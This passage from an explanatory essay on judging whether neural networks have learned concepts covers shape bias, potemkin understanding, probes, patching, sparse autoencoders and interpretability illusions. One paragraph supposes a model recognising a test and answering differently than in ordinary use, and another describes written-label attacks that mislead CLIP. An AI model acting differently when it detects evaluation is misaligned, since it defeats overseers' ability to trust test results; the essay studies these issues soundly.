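- how strong a visual pattern had to be to remain visible;
- how much colour to include.

The program limited contrast by splitting each picture into coarse and fine waves of brightness and deleting the weakest. Strong waves carry mostly an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mainly texture.

A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34%. The developmental version tuned most strongly for shape reached 90%. Another, tuned for accuracy, reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the normal network (65.0% against 63.0%). A version in between had a shape bias of 83% and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy.

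Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier researchers had emphasised. In a smaller experiment, limiting contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while blur alone gave 41%. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, shape bias was lower than when the pictures improved in the natural order, so the benefit came partly from the order of the pictures and not just from their variety.

Shape bias can rise without a network using shape any better, so a test by Lu and colleagues is more convincing. It uses pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as a landscape, together form a recognisable shape. Their developmental network, which was tuned for shape, identified 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for a normal ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted pictures. It also did better than GPT-4o (15.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%), though both models are now old.

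Another recent method uses event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so capture edges more reliably than surfaces. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ordinary image network partly to imitate one that had learned from such recordings. Its shape bias moved towards the human level. They describe this as a change in preference because Burgert and colleagues had shown that a cue-conflict test does not establish that a network relies on the cue it prefers. In a separate test, shuffling tiles of the picture harmed the new network's performance more than the standard one's, which is evidence that it also relied more on how the parts of the picture were arranged.

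### Which of the original claims still stand

The basic observation from 2018 still stands. On the original cue-conflict images, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks classify by texture much more often than people do. Hermann and colleagues got a similar score for ResNet-50 (19.5%). But the size of the gap depends on the background texture, the permitted labels and how well people can recognise the textures.

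The claim that the bias comes from training now has more support. Burgert and colleagues argue against an *inherent* texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to ImageNet's training data rather than to the networks' design. Later experiments with crops, altered colours and developmental training changed the bias greatly without changing the architecture.

The broader claim that texture matters more than overall shape in ordinary recognition is less certain. BagNet and the rearranged silhouettes show how much a network can recognize from local information, but some of that information consists of pieces of shape. A network's preference when texture and shape conflict also can't show which cue it needs to recognize an ordinary photograph.

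Training on repainted pictures probably does not give a network a human-like grasp of shape, since such networks still do poorly on anagrams and on shapes hidden in scenes. The training can improve accuracy and robustness, but a higher shape bias may not be the reason. In Doshi and colleagues' comparison, robustness to noise correlated more strongly with the anagram score (0.81) than with shape bias (0.62). Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repainting the training pictures improved robustness independently of shape bias. Repainting makes the training pictures much more varied, which may help even if the network learns little about shape.

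## What behaviour alone cannot show

A network's shape bias can rise without the network getting any better at using shape. This is one case of a general problem that philosophers call *underdetermination*, in which the evidence fits more than one explanation. For a network and a set of test images, the argument is short:

1. A test uses a finite number of inputs.
2. Different computations can give the same answers to all of them.
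3. Matching answers on the test therefore do not establish which computation the network uses.

A single network can go through two such computations during training. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. In under 1,000 steps, it answered at least 99% of its training questions correctly, but it got nearly every new question wrong for tens of thousands more steps. At about 79,000 steps, it reached 99% on the new questions too. The early and late versions could be told apart by their answers to new questions, but not by their answers to the training questions.

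### When answers are enough

Some questions are only about answers within a known range. Suppose a factory uses a network to check whether bottles have caps, always with the same camera, lighting and bottles. The owner needs to know how often it makes mistakes, not how it works. A network with an error rate of $p$ gets $n$ random pictures right with a probability of

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

This falls to 5% when $pn=\ln 20\approx 3$. If the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 random pictures from the factory, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, whatever computation it uses.

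This is a good reply to the underdetermination argument as long as the pictures the network is used on come from the same population as the test pictures and nobody changes the network. It fails if the factory starts using green glass. It also fails if a single rare mistake would be disastrous, because an error rate below 1 in 1,000 still allows such a mistake. It rarely helps with claims about concepts, because people apply a word such as "face" far outside any population a researcher has sampled.

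### A test of closed outlines

Funke and colleagues, who questioned the recognition gap for minimal images, also studied whether a network could learn what a closed outline is. Each picture contained an outline with three to nine straight sides. The outline was closed in half of the pictures and had a gap of 20 to 50 pixels in the rest. To make the task harder, the pictures also contained 10 to 25 extra lines, each straight or with one bend.

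People saw two pictures for a tenth of a second each and said which one contained the closed outline. They were right 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet and then on 14,000 of these pictures, classified new ones with 99.95% accuracy. This accuracy alone does not show that the network had learned the concept of a closed outline.

Funke and colleagues then tested it on 15 variants of the pictures without further training.

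| Change to the pictures | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra lines, more sides, or small curved outlines | High |
| Large curved outlines, or lines without soft grey edges | Lower |
| Different line width, different line colour, or dashed curved outlines | At or near chance |

People should find all of these easy, although the researchers tested them only on black lines and white lines. People were right 91% of the time with white lines.

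To test whether the task required a view of the whole outline, Funke and colleagues trained the version of BagNet that uses only 33-pixel patches, and it reached nearly 90% accuracy. Its strongest evidence for an open outline was a short line with a loose end. The extra lines had loose ends too, but their straight parts were about as long as a patch or longer, so a short line with a loose end almost always came from a gap in the outline. This shortcut remained even though the researchers had made the open and closed pictures in nearly identical pairs to prevent shortcuts.

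The ResNet and BagNet did well on different variants. When the researchers gave the bent extra lines one long part and one short part, loose ends on short lines appeared in both open and closed pictures. BagNet failed on these pictures but the ResNet did well, so the ResNet cannot have depended heavily on BagNet's cue. It might have used another local cue, or it might have followed the whole outline but only for dark lines of a certain width. After two rounds of tests and a second network built for the purpose, Funke and colleagues could rule out one explanation of the ResNet's 99.95% score but could not say which of the others was right.

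### Sufficient and necessary features

A feature is *sufficient* for a task if a system can do the task using that feature alone, and *necessary* if no system can do the task without it. BagNet reached nearly 90% accuracy on closed outlines using only local features, so local features are sufficient for that accuracy and seeing the whole outline is not necessary. This result doesn't show that any other network, or any person, uses local features.

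People often mistake a helpful feature for a necessary one. In earlier work on a set of 23 visual puzzles, small networks failed the puzzles that ask whether two shapes are the same, while a version with an attention mechanism succeeded. The researchers concluded that feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, was probably important. But when Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback, on 28,000 pictures for each puzzle, it scored over 90% on all 23, which showed that feedback had helped one kind of network but was not necessary for the task.

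A network and a person can show the same illusion for different reasons. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture of coloured rings seems to turn. Researchers have reproduced the illusion in a network, but in people it depends on small eye movements or blinks, and the network has no equivalent of either.

### Performance and competence

A person who understands multiplication may still get 4,817 × 3,962 wrong without a pencil. Linguists and developmental psychologists call what someone knows their *competence* and what they do on a particular occasion their *performance*. Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A network and a person can perform differently for reasons that have little to do with the concept being tested, such as memory limits or how the task is presented, so failing a test does not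 prove that a network lacks the concept.

We already allow for this when we judge people. They scored 88%, but they saw each picture for only a tenth of a second, so we don't conclude that they understand closed outlines less well than a ResNet does.

Funke and colleagues made a similar allowance for the network. The network gives each picture a score and calls the outline open or closed depending on whether the score is above a threshold. White lines might push every score up, so that all the pictures get the same label even though open outlines still score differently from closed ones. They therefore chose the best threshold for each variant. Accuracy with the changed colours was still near chance, so a misplaced threshold was not the problem. Earlier layers of the network might still contain the relevant information. Lonnqvist and colleagues found this with fragmented outlines, where replacing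 the final classifier greatly improved the networks' accuracy.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank, who found that a task's demands beyond the ability being tested can hide that ability in language models too.

The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because someone can excuse any failure by saying that the competence is there but hidden. That claim is useful only if whoever makes it identifies the obstacle and predicts that removing it will improve performance. In the multiplication example, we can test the prediction by giving the person a pencil.

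### Are networks good models of human vision?

Vision scientists disagree about how much weight to give a network's success at predicting human responses. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, dispute the common claim that deep networks are the best models of how people recognise objects. The claim rests on how accurately the networks label objects and how well they predict people's mistakes and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues reply that good predictions do not require a shared mechanism. In an example they borrow from Guest and Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways.

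Bowers and colleagues also object that the pictures in these studies usually differ in many ways at once. Photographs of faces tend to share colours and textures as well as a shape, so a network that responds to texture might predict brain activity that depends on shape. Benchmarks then average over all the pictures. If one network predicts people's answers to 95% of photographs and 35% of line drawings, and another predicts 65% of both, they get the same average, which hides a difference that researchers would want to know about. Bowers and colleagues want to judge models by controlled experiments that change one property at a time, and they argue that networks explain "almost no results from psychological research".

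Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) take a milder view in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, calling networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They distinguish a *statistical model*, which only has to predict the answers, from a *mechanistic model*, which also has to identify what causes them. They consider networks statistical models at best, because methods for explaining a network's decisions are still immature.

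Wichmann and Geirhos do value prediction, especially for individual pictures. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of pictures ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). Agreement well above 82% would mean that they tend to find the same pictures hard, which is much more informative than having the same accuracy. Wichmann and Geirhos also warn that simple models may be unable to predict something as complex as object recognition, so good predictions may require an opaque model.

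Both articles argue that prediction is not enough, and the results with closed outlines support them, because high accuracy on that task concealed at least one unexpected way of doing it. But being a good model of human vision is a stricter requirement than having learned the intended concept. A network could process images very differently from a brain and still call the right things faces because of the right features.

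### The same picture from different networks

New pictures showed that the two networks in the closed-outline study differed, but Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks agree on every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Kumar and colleagues gave the conventionally trained network the same layers as the evolved one, started it from random weights and trained it to copy the evolved network's output.

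The skull is nearly symmetrical. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and later layers build on them. In the trained copy, the two sides do not match until the final output. Changing one weight can make the evolved network's skull wink, but in the copy it only distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal organisation "fractured" because it handles the two halves separately, and "entangled" because changing one thing disturbs others.

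This evidence has limits. Extending it from such tiny networks to large models relies on analogy. A layer can also look disorganised when its units are examined one at a time, yet hold tidy information in combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by plotting the main combinations and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the copy still looked disorganised. They also chose which weight changes to print, though they published the full set.

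Later work suggests that conventional training does not have to end in disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's special wiring, randomised the other weights and retrained them. The retrained network was partly tidy, with many symmetrical units. They got a similar result by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not produce this result. To measure tidiness, they changed one weight at a time and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed a skull. This measure is rough, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

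Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, instead changed the training by adding a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal responses. They rewarded the first network when its responses were easy to reconstruct. A network trained this way drew a butterfly almost identical to an ordinary network's, but its internal patterns were much more regular. On division modulo 97, the method cut the training needed to answer new questions by a factor of about 12. This is some evidence that regular internal organisation helps a network generalise, at least in arithmetic.

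If so, the difference matters even when the networks give the same answers, because it affects how further training changes them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that learn something new and may lose what they learned before.

Kumar and colleagues also give an example from language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese in all three attempts. GPT-4 gets both right, but its correct answers could come from either one general way of adding or separate methods that now cover more cases.

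### Correct definitions and failed use

With people, a short exam is usually enough. Somebody who can define a haiku can normally recognise one, so we don't ask them to judge a thousand poems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let $F_h$ be all the interpretations that people actually hold, including mistaken ones. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if nobody with a mistaken interpretation could answer all of them correctly:

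$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

People misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone might believe that the second line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven, and one question would reveal the mistake. Passing an exam is therefore good evidence that a person has the concept, because there are few misunderstandings to rule out. If a language model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may pass the same exam without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages in the story about Potemkin.

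Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. When judging whether something was an example, the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the figure so that guessing would score 1.

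These results show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model of that generation could use the concept. It is less certain that they show a kind of misunderstanding people never have, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. They offer examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but examples cannot show how often people would fail. Students also recite definitions they can't apply. The researchers tried to allow for this by requiring several correct judgements as well as a definition, but later accuracy improved only modestly.

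Producing an example also takes more than knowing the concept. In the best-known case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues treat such contradictions as a sign that the model's concept is incoherent. But a person who understands rhyme and is bad at writing verse would do the same, so the contradiction could instead be a failure of performance. A model that could not recognise its own bad rhymes would be a clearer case of missing competence. In a separate check, models disagreed with their own examples about 11% of the time on average. The rate varied greatly even among models of similar age, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o, and we cannot infer much from these figures about the models of late 2026.

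### When the question changes the task

An image classifier does the same task every time, but a vision-language model's task depends on its instructions, as when a change of wording altered the answers about illusory faces. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* shows how large this effect can be. When asked a question of fact, such as which of two lines was actually longer, the models gave the illusion answer between 0.4% and 13% of the time. When the researcher told them the true answer and then asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusion answer between 71% and 89% of the time. Because the pictures were the same, neither range measures whether the models see the illusion independently of the question.

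Even a short phrase in a question can affect the answer. Some questions began with a false statement and continued, "Even so, which line looks longer?" On control images with no illusion, Sonnet mostly named the side in the false statement, while Haiku without step-by-step reasoning mostly named the opposite side. The words "even so" apparently led Haiku to give an answer that contrasted with the statement. A researcher who used only that wording could mistake the way a model interprets the phrase for evidence about its vision.

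### When a model recognises the test

In the illusion experiment, the models sometimes seemed to recall the usual answer to a famous picture. For five of the illusions, they gave the illusion answer for at least 90% of the control images, from which the researcher had removed whatever causes the illusion. They reported triangles and movement that people would not see in those images. In a preliminary check, summaries of their reasoning showed the models naming the illusion and its usual answer before they responded.

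Using new pictures only partly solves the problem, because a model can work out an answer from similar questions in its training data without having seen the exact one. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a newsletter post, calls this "approximate retrieval".

A model might also recognise a test, whatever the picture shows, and answer differently than it would in ordinary use. This is a more serious problem because it undermines the reply about known ranges. The factory owner could rely on the test because the test pictures came from the same population as the pictures in use. If a model's answers depend on signs of a test, such as a fixed list of options or an oddly artificial picture, test inputs and ordinary inputs are different populations, even when they show the same objects. More questions of the same kind would not help, since they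 would all carry the same signs.

The tests in this field are easy to recognise because hardly anyone otherwise asks an assistant whether a shuffled patch of handbag is a human, an animal, a cartoon or an alien. A researcher could use the same picture in an ordinary request, such as one for a holiday album caption, and compare the answers. A difference would show that the setting matters, but it might come from the changed task rather than from the model recognising a test. Even if the answers matched, the model might still have recognised the test from something in the request that the researcher had not disguised.

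## What internal evidence adds, and its own failures

A network's answers can fit several explanations of how it works, and looking inside the network can help choose between them. Tests that use only inputs and outputs give *behavioural evidence*. *Mechanistic evidence* comes from measuring or changing the internal computations that produce an output. The noise experiments with DINOv2 and DINOv3 gave some mechanistic evidence, because scaling down certain internal directions changed how well the networks found objects.

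Information can be present in a network without affecting its answer. Suppose a network has one internal unit that is active when an object is round and another that is active when it is red. The network answers "ball" if three times the first unit plus zero times the second exceeds 2. Anyone who records the second unit can tell whether the object is red, but switching that unit off never changes the answer. The second unit therefore doesn't represent a concept by Freiesleben's definition.

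### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe tests whether information is present:

1. Show the network labelled images and record the activations $h$ at one layer.
2. Leave the network unchanged, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ predicts the label.
3. Measure the accuracy on new images.

High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the property from that layer, but not that the rest of the network does.

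In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to find where vision-language models lose information. They averaged the visual encoder's output over the whole image and trained a probe on the result. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that good results did not come just from the probe learning the task. The table compares the probe's results with LLaVA-1.5's written answers.

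| Task | Probe on visual encoder | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Relative position of objects | 50.2% | 63.0% | 25% |

The encoder separates dog breeds well, but the answers hardly reflect this. A language model that saw no picture got 11.6% of the breeds right. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, and Chandhok and colleagues think the language part therefore never learned to use what the encoder provides. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled pictures of the breeds. But a probe on the language part's output had the same advantage and reached only 25.9%, so this training doesn't explain the whole gap.

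The last row shows the opposite problem. A probe can miss information that is present, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. Chandhok and colleagues blame the visual encoder for losing information about position, but a larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 74% of these questions correctly while the probe on its encoder stayed at about 50%. The language part receives the picture only through that encoder, and a language model without a picture scored 25.6%, close to guessing. The encoder must therefore have passed on information about position that the probe missed, perhaps because averaging over the image removes much of it.

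### Removing and replacing activations

*Ablation* tests whether a network needs a component. A researcher sets the component's activation to zero, or to its average, and checks whether the answers change. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that ablating certain units can remove a concept from image captions. If nothing changes, the network may never have used the component, or another component may have taken over. If the answers do change, it may be because zero is an unusual value and disrupts later stages.

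*Activation patching* replaces an activation with a realistic value taken from another input:

1. Choose two inputs with different correct answers, such as a picture of a circle and a picture of a square with the same question.
2. Run the network on the square and store its activations.
3. Run it on the circle, but replace the activations at one place with the stored ones.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards "square".

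If $P$ is the probability of "square" in each run, the usual score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{circle}}}{P_{\text{square}}-P_{\text{circle}}}.$$

Suppose the probability is 2% for the circle, 96% for the square and 49% after patching. The score is then 0.5, so the replaced activations account for half of the difference.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) shows why ablation and patching can seem to give conflicting results. Its main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, produces its answer at the last position of the input, after the image and the question. Information from the image can reach that position directly or through the words of the question. Salazar and colleagues replaced the activations at those words with activations from a different picture. When the model had to name an object in a photograph, 97% of its answers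 still followed the original image, so it normally uses the direct route for this task. When it was asked where one object was relative to another, 91% of its answers followed the replacement activations.

When they then blocked the direct route, accuracy at naming objects did not fall, because the information could also travel through the words. In another test, they gave the model visual noise but inserted the word activations from a real photograph, and it still named 82% of the objects. Someone who had only blocked the direct route could have concluded that the model does not use it. Ablation shows what a model can do without a component, which may differ from what it does with it.

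The route also depended on the instructions. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object naming relied partly on the route through the words, although accuracy hardly changed. Tests with illusory faces often use such lists, so a model may process a face-like socket differently in the test than when someone asks what is in the picture without listing possible answers.

### Curves, from drawings to weights

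In *circuit analysis*, researchers try to explain how connected units carry out a computation. They work out what a unit responds to, trace its inputs back through the weights, describe what the units compute together, and test that description. The most thorough example in vision began with stimulus probes.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. Each unit seemed to detect curves in a particular orientation. They borrowed a method from neuroscience and drew artificial curves with different radii and orientations. Some drawings made a unit respond 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. As they rotated a curve, one unit's response fell and another's rose. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the corner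 became rounder.

Good drawings can't show what else a unit responds to, so Cammarata sorted over 800 photographic crops by hand without knowing how strongly each had activated one of the units. The strongest responses were nearly all to curves, but such responses are rare. When the researchers weighted each response by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labelling missed. That is plausible, but the evidence that the unit detects only curves is weaker than the evidence that it detects curves.

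Researchers worked out from a network's weights how its earlier units for lines and edges combine into curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same method, and its units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did. Their description of the algorithm was therefore complete enough to build a working version, which is much stronger evidence than a list of images that activate a unit. But curve detection is an early step in vision, and nobody has explained a network's concept of a face in comparable detail.

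The ten units left gaps between some orientations. A possible reason is that a layer can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate such features. It turns a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, of which only a few entries are active at a time, and then reconstructs $x$ from the list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \bar{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

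Here $\sigma$ is a function such as a ReLU, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises activity in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at what activates each entry of $z$ and guess its meaning. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports entries that respond to curves in the missing orientations, and checks them with the same kind of drawings.

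### Written labels in CLIP

Research on CLIP shows how behavioural and internal tests can build on each other. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read text in images. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, then looked for the units involved. They found one that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

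If the same unit responds to an object and to related text, writing that text on a picture of something else might change the label the picture gets. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a test of this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with the text added in eight places. Without the text, a classifier built on CLIP labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

| Added text | Intended wrong label | Source of the text | Success rate |
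|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Inspecting units | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying category names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Inspecting units | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting units | 36.4% |

Trying category names required no internal evidence and also found effective words, including "pizza" and "iPod". But it would never have led to "meow", which isn't a category name. Examining the units helped by turning up stimuli that a person might not have thought of.

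Inspecting units one at a time can also miss something the network has learned. OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no single unit for the city. They think a combination of units represents it.

Other models made similar errors. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes the SCAM benchmark, on which written labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

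In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong labels on photographs and trained two linear probes at every layer of several CLIP models, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network, to more than 99% at the last layer.

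This showed where the information appeared, but not whether it caused the errors. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which collect information from different parts of the image. Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to the area with text. Starting with the highest-ranked head, they switched off each head's contribution to the overall description of the image. They kept a head switched off only if this reduced the errors, and stopped before accuracy on normal pictures fell by one percentage point.

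Hufe and colleagues switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on ImageNet photographs with wrong written labels, and by up to 31 points on other collections, which included photographs of real written labels. They also tried adjusting the selected heads gradually instead of switching them off. As these heads' attention to the image increased, the model became more likely to answer with the written word.

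In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that a head's attention shows where it collects information but not what it passes on. They trained a sparse dictionary, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, with a separate encoder for each head. In some heads, most of the resulting features responded to images that looked alike, while in others most responded to images with little in common except similar writing. Shifting the second kind of head's attention away from the image raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by up to 46.9% and lowered it on normal ones by at most about 1%.

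The same sequence could work for illusory faces. A photograph of a face-like socket and a copy with its parts rearranged would make a good pair for activation patching, because the two pictures contain almost the same parts. If copying a few activations from the first picture to the second made the network answer "face", a researcher could predict that the same activations would matter for a face-like handbag or car front, and test this on new pictures.

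### Testing the parts of a concept

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned parts of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts into tests. They drew pictures in 18 categories with invented names. Each category combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, had smooth ovals arranged horizontally. They tested five image networks, using a linear classifier to choose the category from each network's output.

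| Property | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The label changes correctly when only a relevant part of the picture changes | About 98% correct |
| Reusable | A linear probe for one part, such as "oval", works in categories it has not seen | About 75% in the hardest version |
| Modular | Removing one part from the activations leaves the others detectable | Mostly passed |
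| Causal | Removing a part stops the classifier from using it to choose the label | All five failed |

The first test depended on the training pictures. When 99% of the examples in each category shared a colour, networks already trained on other images were right about 75% of the time on pictures without that link between colour and category, still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing.

The last two rows together show why a successful probe is not enough. To remove "oval", Lovering and Pavlick found the direction in the activations that best separated ovals from other shapes and removed the differences along it. The probe could then no longer detect ovals reliably, but the classifier still told them from rectangles, so it must have been using information that the removal left behind.

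One explanation is that the networks represent "horizontal ovals" as a single unit, separate from "horizontal" and "oval". Another is that the removal was incomplete. Removing further directions damaged all the parts, including those Lovering and Pavlick wanted to keep. They say they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the networks' concepts or in the method, and that newer methods might give a different result.

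### Pictures of units that mislead

Researchers often use activation maximisation to generate the image that most strongly activates an internal unit, and call the result a *feature visualisation*. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that these images can be changed almost at will while the network's behaviour stays the same.

Geirhos and colleagues added a small detector that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images that arise during activation maximisation, with 99.49% accuracy. When the input was a photograph, a unit responded to feathers as before. When it was synthetic, the added connections passed on the response of a different unit. The visualisation could show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa for a unit that responded to feathers in photographs. InceptionV1's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7% after they changed the visualisations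 of its whole last layer.

A second method needed no detector. Suppose that photographs never raise a unit's response above 10, but activation maximisation raises it to 50. An added filter that outputs nothing until the response passes 10 never affects how the network processes photographs, but it can determine what the visualisation shows. Geirhos and colleagues used this idea to make the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

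Both methods require someone to tamper with the network. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks and found that visualisations and photographs mostly activate different paths. So an image that excites a "cat" unit may reveal little about how the network recognises real cats. The evidence for curve detectors is safer because it also includes drawings and photographs, although the search for faint curves relied partly on visualisations.

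Real examples can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in BERT, a language model from Google. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

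Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, compared with 14% of the sets chosen at random. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which combine all the units in arbitrary proportions, so the result for units is weak evidence that individual units have meanings of their own. Each unit also had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

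Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but they vary with the collection. A random direction can serve as a control, as a control image does in other tests. If its top sentences resemble one another as closely as a unit's do, the resemblance is not evidence that the unit represents a concept. For an image network, a researcher would also want to check whether a unit that responds to faces in portraits still responds to them in street scenes and drawings.

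### Interventions that open an unused path

Patching can change a network's answer even when the patched activations don't normally carry the information, so a changed answer is less direct evidence than it seems. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for patches that change only one direction within a layer.

Consider a network that takes in a number, copies it to units A and C, and leaves unit B at zero. Its output is $2B+C$, so the output equals the input and only C matters. Now run it on the number 1 and patch in activations from a run on the number 5, but only along the direction in which A and B increase together. The average of A and B was 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. B becomes 2, and the output is

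$$2\times 2+1=5.$$

The patch changed the answer by using the information in A to switch on B, even though A has no effect on the output and B is normally inactive. Patching the place where the network stores the number would have changed the answer in the same way. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute how much this matters. They argue that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions under the definition, and that the examples from real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. In the small example, at least, patching A, B and C separately exposes the problem, since patching A or B alone leaves the output at 1, while patching C alone changes it to 5.

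### Evidence for and against sparse autoencoders

Sparse methods found the missing curve detectors and the text-reading heads in CLIP, and drawings or interventions then confirmed these features. These methods have done less well as general-purpose tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help detect properties of text when training examples are few, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from later ones. The features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

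Researchers can also find plausible features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic ratings of how well short descriptions fitted the features were similar to those for trained models. As with random directions in BERT, a feature that is easy to describe may reflect patterns in the data rather than anything the network has learned.

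This is less damaging to the work on CLIP, which tested whether changing particular heads reduced particular errors. If researchers use a sparse autoencoder only to decide where to look, they can rule out bad candidates with a later intervention.

### Tests with a planted answer

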